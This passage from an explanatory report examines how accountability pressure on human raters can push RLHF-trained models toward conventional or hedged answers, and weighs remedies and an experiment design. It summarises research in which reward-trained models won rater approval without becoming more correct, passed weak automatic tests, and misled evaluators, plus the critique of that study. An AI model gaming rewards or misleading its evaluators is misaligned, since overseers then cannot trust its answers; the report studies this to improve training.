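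The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this effect but also distorts the result, because it pulls the trained model towards the starting model's habits rather than the raters' actual split. If the starting model almost never gives one of the responses, the trained model may not either, even if many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama 2 and OPT, two open models from Meta. The starting models often put nearly all the probability on one response of the pair, while the reward models' preferences were much less lopsided. The researchers suspect this was partly due to differences in length, since a longer text usually has a lower probability.

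They propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the model's answers match the split in the reward model's preferences. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch by 29% to 41%. This is an obvious improvement on matters of taste. On the disease question, matching would stop training from magnifying the raters' mistakes, but also from magnifying their good judgment. A perfect match would leave the model answering "2%" 45% of the time in the case where standard training brings it down to 5%. But when 55% of raters choose "2%", it would also hold the model at 55% instead of 76%.

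#### Fine-tuning does not always narrow answers

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model on examples of good answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that it has no built-in tendency to make answers too uniform. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question coincided, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are more uniform.

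Four models were trained on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. One model became much more uniform before it improved, so training on a small amount of data could make the problem worse. In a similar test on computer programs, two of the models started too varied and two too uniform, and all four moved closer to the human level.

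If 30% of the example answers were "2%", a model that learned the examples well would give that answer about 30% of the time. Training on comparisons instead pushes the model towards whichever answer earns more reward. Skobelev and colleagues note that the resulting narrowing, called preference collapse, can persist however much preference data a developer collects. They also cite a partial exception, a 2024 study by Kirk and others in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of responses to general instructions.

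Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. They asked models to write stories and had another model label features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger models wrote more varied stories before the later stages of training, but less varied ones afterwards. In the team's own training runs, adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

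The two results are compatible because Skobelev and colleagues tested whether a trained model's answers were as varied as the ones it learned from, while Springer and colleagues tested whether they were as varied as the model's answers before training. A model that faithfully copies conventional examples will become more conventional. A developer who finds uniform answers in a finished model therefore cannot assume that defensive raters caused them.

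### Approval without correctness

Conventional answers become harmful when a model earns more approval without being right more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such a result for questions about long stories and for programming problems. They trained models to earn high rewards and asked people to judge whether answers from before and after training were correct. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments on this kind of task and the other on votes from the Chatbot Arena website.

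| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

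Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators who judged the stories had a reason to care about accuracy, since they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. But they had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and raters who want to be right won't have a high κ if they have no time to check the answer. The experiment did not vary whether evaluators had to justify their decisions, so it provides no evidence about λ.

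Many researchers took the study as a demonstration that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found serious problems with the set-up. The reward models for the story questions were not given the stories. The language model was given only the opening part of each, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86% to 88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not distinguish a correct answer from a merely plausible one.

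The researchers reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. However, even without the full text, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the other changes also mattered.

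*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They said they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, and they stand by their claim. Withholding the story sets κ to zero, and the dispute is about how often real rating comes close to that. A rater with two minutes and no calculator may be fairly close to zero, but a developer who gave a reward model no access to the source would be creating the problem unnecessarily.

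Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. They still consider the general risk plausible, and say that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in released products. But nobody reviews users' choices, which is an important difference from hired raters. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary training, and no evidence about whether accountability makes it larger.

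### Answers a computer can check

A developer can avoid much of the problem by rewarding correctness directly. The disease question has a definite answer, so a program can check the model's figure against it, and the reward for the figure then doesn't depend on how easy it is to justify. With the same 0.4 advantage in quality, the correct answer's share would rise from 30% to 96%.

The benefit can outlast this stage of training. If the developer then trained the model on the choices of defensive raters, with a reward gap of −0.2, the share of correct answers would fall from 96% to 76%. Without the earlier training, it would fall from 30% to 5%. The drop from 96% would be smaller if the model had become more certain, and larger if the developer trained for several rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

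An automatic check can reward incorrect answers if it tests too little. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a rule the team chose to imitate people's rather superficial checking. Approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, although the language model also didn't see some problems in full. Shapira and colleagues would call a check that rewards the wrong outcome a specification failure, meaning the developer described the goal badly. That is easier to fix than a bias shared by thousands of raters, because the developer can add more tests.

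Many questions can't be checked this way. A program can confirm the figure of 2%, but it cannot easily judge whether the explanation would help a worried patient, or whether "more for someone with symptoms" is a useful qualification or an attempt to avoid blame. If raters judge those parts, defensive preferences can still influence their ratings, and a model could learn to surround a correct figure with enough hedging to make it useless. And if the person who writes the answer key shares the common belief that the answer is 95%, the program will reward that mistake every time.

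## How could raters be held to account without rewarding the safe answer?

Most remedies for defensive rating keep the checks but change what raters have to answer for, or when they hear about it. The evidence for some remedies comes from people who judge AI answers, and for others only from psychology experiments or other kinds of work. None of the AI projects in the table measured whether the remedy made raters less likely to choose a safe answer over a correct one.

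| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Hiding the audience's view and announcing accountability before the judgment | Psychology laboratories |
| Marking judgments against verified answers | Laboratories and forecasting; AI answers, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues |
| Test items whose correct answer is unusual | AI projects use test items, but Dubois and colleagues chose theirs for agreement |
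| Scoring correctness separately | AI answers, in the HelpSteer datasets |
| Reminding people of regret | Psychology laboratories |
| Asking for the best case for the less familiar answer | American intelligence agencies have a similar standard |
| Keeping minority judgments | AI answers, in the updated HelpSteer2 dataset |

### Whom raters answer to, and when they find out

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". The idea draws on research he and Jennifer Lerner reviewed in 1999.

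A developer could meet these conditions fairly easily. It would tell raters before their first comparison that a knowledgeable reviewer may ask about any of their choices, and it would hide the reviewer's answer and the majority's until they had submitted their own. The main drawback is that raters get less guidance about what the developer wants, so their ratings will probably be less consistent.

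Hiding the audience's view is harder in a real workplace than in a laboratory. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that most of the experiments that found benefits left participants unaware of what their evaluators considered good reasoning. People in organisations usually know the approved procedure and may follow it even when it is defective. Raters with detailed guidelines are in a similar position. Their guidelines could still make correctness the top priority without revealing which answer the reviewer thinks is correct.

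These conditions are not always enough. In the decoy experiment by Connolly and colleagues, the accountable students learned before choosing that someone with unknown views would evaluate them, but they were no less susceptible to the decoy than the controls. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability has no effect on biases that come purely from not knowing a formal rule. A rater who has never learned to use base rates is therefore unlikely to work out "2%" just because someone might question her. She needs training, or an answer that includes the calculation.

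### Marking raters against the truth

If a rater's record depends on whether her choices turn out to be right, a reviewer's opinion of them matters less. Patil and colleagues call this outcome accountability, as opposed to process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss both for intelligence analysts and argue that scoring accuracy can protect dissenters, because an analyst who suffers for an unpopular view can expect compensation if she turns out to be right. A rater who picks "2%" would have similar protection.

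Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability, finding that it led people to search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities more accurately. Patil and colleagues doubt that the comparison was fair. People who answered for their process could usually expect an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while those who answered for outcomes sometimes received only a bonus. Forecasting research offers some support for combining the two. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcomes.

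Neither result gives much assurance about the disease question. Patil and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by de Langhe and others in which outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that depended on an overall impression. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time and accepted many wrong answers, even though they were paid extra for correct decisions. A developer who marks raters against the correct answers also has to pay for the time it takes to find those answers.

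Luck is another difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers set it out with a simple model in which a worker's pay is

w = s + by, with y = a + e.

Suppose workers receive a fixed salary plus a bonus based on measured output, which depends on both effort and luck. The more luck affects the output, the more workers prefer a fixed salary with no bonus. Luck affects test scores a good deal when the test is short. On a 20-item test, the score of a rater who is right 80% of the time would typically vary by about nine percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake her for a weaker or stronger rater.

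#### Which questions go into the test

Test items with known answers help only if enough of those answers are unusual. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of summer in Phoenix, Arizona, where a forecaster can be right nearly every day by always predicting no rain. If the conventional answer is right for 90 of 100 test items, a rater who always picks it scores 90. A colleague who works through every item and gets 85% right, among both the conventional and the unusual ones, scores 85. With 50 items of each kind, the first rater would score 50 and the colleague would still score 85.

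A test with many surprising correct answers could teach raters to pick whichever answer looks odd. The developer can discourage this by reporting separate scores for surprising and conventional items, since a rater who always picks the odd answer will do badly on the conventional ones. Experts also have to write and verify the questions, and replace them when contractors start to recognise them. Managers may also be tempted to make the test easier. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar behaviour at the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers who earned bonuses only if earnings rose shifted the timing of shipments and payments to make sure of an increase.

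### Asking raters a different question

Many rating projects do not specify which qualities should decide a rater's choice. Hou and colleagues recommend clearer criteria for judging citations and tools that show raters the relevant passages. Developers can likewise have raters score correctness before anything else. A rater could then give "I'm not certain, but about 2%" full marks for correctness and a low mark for tone, whereas a single overall choice might record only that she disliked the answer.

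Scoring correctness and tone separately would not help a rater who wrongly believes the answer is 95%, because she would still mark "2%" as incorrect. Separate scores also take longer to collect, and Wilson and Schooler's course experiment suggests that assessing many attributes can worsen a choice. It may be better to have people who know the subject judge correctness and have others judge tone.

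A reminder of possible regret takes much less work, since it adds only a couple of sentences to the instructions. It removed the decoy effect in Connolly and colleagues' experiments, although the replication left that result in doubt. They also cite a 1992 study by Simonson that suggests a reminder could backfire. People who thought about later regret tended to choose an expensive product with a good reputation over a cheaper one from an unknown brand. Many raters would likewise see "95%" as the safe choice, so a reminder could push them toward it. Reminding them that they might later find they had rejected a correct answer could be safer than a general warning about regret, but these studies didn't test that wording.

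Developers could also ask raters to write the best case for the less familiar answer before they choose. Tetlock and Mellers list "alternative analysis" among the standards that American intelligence analysts had to meet from 2007, but offer no evidence that this standard improved their work. For the disease question, the best case for "2%" is the calculation, so a rater might convince herself that the answer is right by writing it out. On other questions, she might convince herself of an unusual answer that is wrong. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to plausible but unsound arguments, and they warn that required procedures can turn into rituals. Asking raters to argue for both answers would be fairer but slower, so a developer might reserve it for pairs on which raters disagree.

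### Keeping the dissenting ratings

Hiding views and asking better questions achieve little if a majority vote later discards unusual judgments. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding decision but also record dissenting opinions. A dataset could likewise keep a final label for training alongside every rater's choice and reason.

Developers can also use these records to decide which questions an expert should check. If 30% of raters choose the correct answer, "2%", a majority vote among five will usually be wrong, but the vote will be split 83% of the time. A developer who sends every split vote to an expert would therefore usually catch the mistake.

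The expert would have many questions to review. Even on a question where the conventional answer is right and 80% of raters choose it, five raters would disagree 67% of the time. Sending her only the three-to-two votes would reduce that to 26%, but she would then see only 44% of the questions like the disease question. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving disagreement is expensive and that it is difficult to tell a genuine difference of opinion from a mistake. The method also cannot recover an opinion that every rater was too cautious to express.

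### Would less checking do the job?

Even if checks make raters defensive, removing them may lead raters to stop trying. One contractor admitted to choosing at random despite existing checks, and in Quinn and Schlenker's experiment, people who wanted to be accurate but had no audience still conformed.

Removing checks on raters could reduce their bias toward conventional answers but make the data worse overall, because some raters would become careless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the conventional answer is right on 70% of questions and an unusual answer is right on the rest. With checks, raters choose wrongly on 10% of the questions with conventional answers and 40% of those with unusual answers, or 19% overall. Without checks, attentive raters are still wrong on 10% of the conventional questions but on only 30% of the unusual ones, while a fifth of all raters click at random and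 are wrong half the time. The error rate falls from 40% to 34% on the unusual questions but rises from 10% to 18% on the conventional ones, which raises the overall rate to 23%.

A developer can catch random clicking without making raters defensive. It can check whether they opened both answers, spent a plausible amount of time on them and noticed an obvious error, and not penalize them for which answer they preferred. Careful raters would have little to fear from these checks, though some careless ones would pass.

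### An experiment on accountable raters

None of the studies of AI raters described so far randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability and counted how often they chose a safe answer over a correct one. Such an experiment would need questions with verified answers and raters who could follow the proofs.

Each rater might compare 24 pairs of answers, in three sets of eight. In the first set, the correct answer is unusual and the wrong one is conventional, as with "2%" and "95%". In the second, the conventional answer is correct. In the third, one answer is committed and the other is hedged. The committed answer should be wrong in half of these pairs, so that choosing the hedge is sometimes sensible. The hedges should lean towards the conventional answer about as often as towards the unusual one.

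Other people from the same population would first say which answers they expected, so the researchers would not have to guess which ones are conventional. The two answers in a pair should match in length, style and number of sources, and both should show their reasoning.

The researchers would assign raters at random to five groups.

| Group | Does the rater write reasons? | Who or what judges her choice? |
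|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | No | Nobody |
| Reasons only | Yes, and then throws them away | Nobody |
| Known audience | Yes | A reviewer who expects the conventional answer |
| Unknown audience | Yes | A reviewer whose views she does not know |
| Truth | No | A verified answer key |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of putting reasons into words. Comparing the reasons-only group with either audience group shows the effect of expecting an evaluation, and comparing the truth group with the anonymous group shows the added effect of scoring.

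A rater who knows a reviewer's opinion may sensibly follow it because it is evidence about the right answer. To keep this evidence from differing between groups, every group should see how most people answered each question in the earlier survey. Raters in the known-audience group would also learn that their reviewer agrees with the majority.

The instructions need to be worded just as carefully. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or friendly curiosity into an interrogation. Average pay should be the same in every group, or the truth group may do better simply because it can earn more.

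Research on how people rate employees offers precedents for parts of this design. In *The social context of accountability*, some raters were led to expect feedback on their justifications, and others a reward based on the quality of their ratings. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) studied how accountability affects the accuracy of ratings separately from their favourability, using 247 students and a videotaped simulation. The equivalent here is to measure whether ratings are right separately from whether they lean towards convention.

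After the last comparison, each rater would say confidentially which answers she believed were correct. A rater who chose "95%" but believed "2%" was protecting herself, while one who believed "95%" made an honest mistake.

#### Bias, caution or carelessness

Raters who wrongly choose the conventional answer more often may have become biased toward it or careless in general, so the increase alone does not prove bias. Similarly, Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to argue that accountability can only trade one kind of error for another unless it changes how well intelligence analysts distinguish true signals from false ones.

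Suppose each pair gives a rater an impression, x, of how strong the case for the unusual answer is. Impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0 when the conventional answer is right and d when the unusual answer is right, so d measures how well she can tell the two situations apart. She picks the unusual answer when x is above a threshold c. Her error rates are then

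wrong conventional choices = Φ(c − d)

wrong unusual choices = 1 − Φ(c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Effect of accountability | d | c | Wrong when the unusual answer is right | Wrong when the conventional answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Rater demands a stronger case for unusual answers | 1 | 0.75 | 40% | 23% |
| Rater becomes less careful | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
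| Rater becomes more careful | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |

With only the first set of questions, the second and third rows would look identical. The second set tells them apart.

Demanding a stronger case for unusual answers can still be sensible caution. If the conventional answer were right 70% of the time, the rater in the second row would make fewer mistakes overall than the rater in the first (28% against 31%). The researchers should therefore tell everyone that the conventional answer is right in half of the first 16 pairs, which removes that reason for favouring it. However, this may make unusual answers feel safer than they do in ordinary work.

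#### How many raters?

Suppose 30% of anonymous raters' choices in the first set are wrong, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.35 is the average of the two error rates.

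Eight judgments from one rater are not independent, since a person who misses one base-rate problem will probably miss others. The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight judgments and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4. Each group then needs about 855 judgments, or 107 raters.

Comparing four groups with the anonymous one creates four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the requirement to 152 raters per group, or 760 in all. At three minutes per comparison, their 24 comparisons each would take 912 hours. The questions should also come from a larger pool, so that the result does not depend on eight particular puzzles. A mixed-effects logistic regression, the method Hou and colleagues used for citations, can allow for differences between raters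 and between questions:

log-odds of a wrong choice = group + set + (group × set) + rater + question.

The term in brackets shows whether accountability affects the two sets of questions differently, which is what separates a lean towards convention from carelessness.

These numbers hold only if raters believe the instructions. In Connolly and colleagues' experiment, only about half the accountable students expected to explain their choices. If only half the raters believed the instructions here, and accountability affected only those raters, a ten-point effect would be measured as five points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,377 independent judgments per group, nearly four times as many as a ten-point rise would need. Making the review believable would take less work than collecting the extra judgments. For instance, a real reviewer could discuss one practice choice with each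 rater in the audience groups before the main task begins. In the unknown-audience group, the reviewer would have to ask questions without revealing which answer he prefers.
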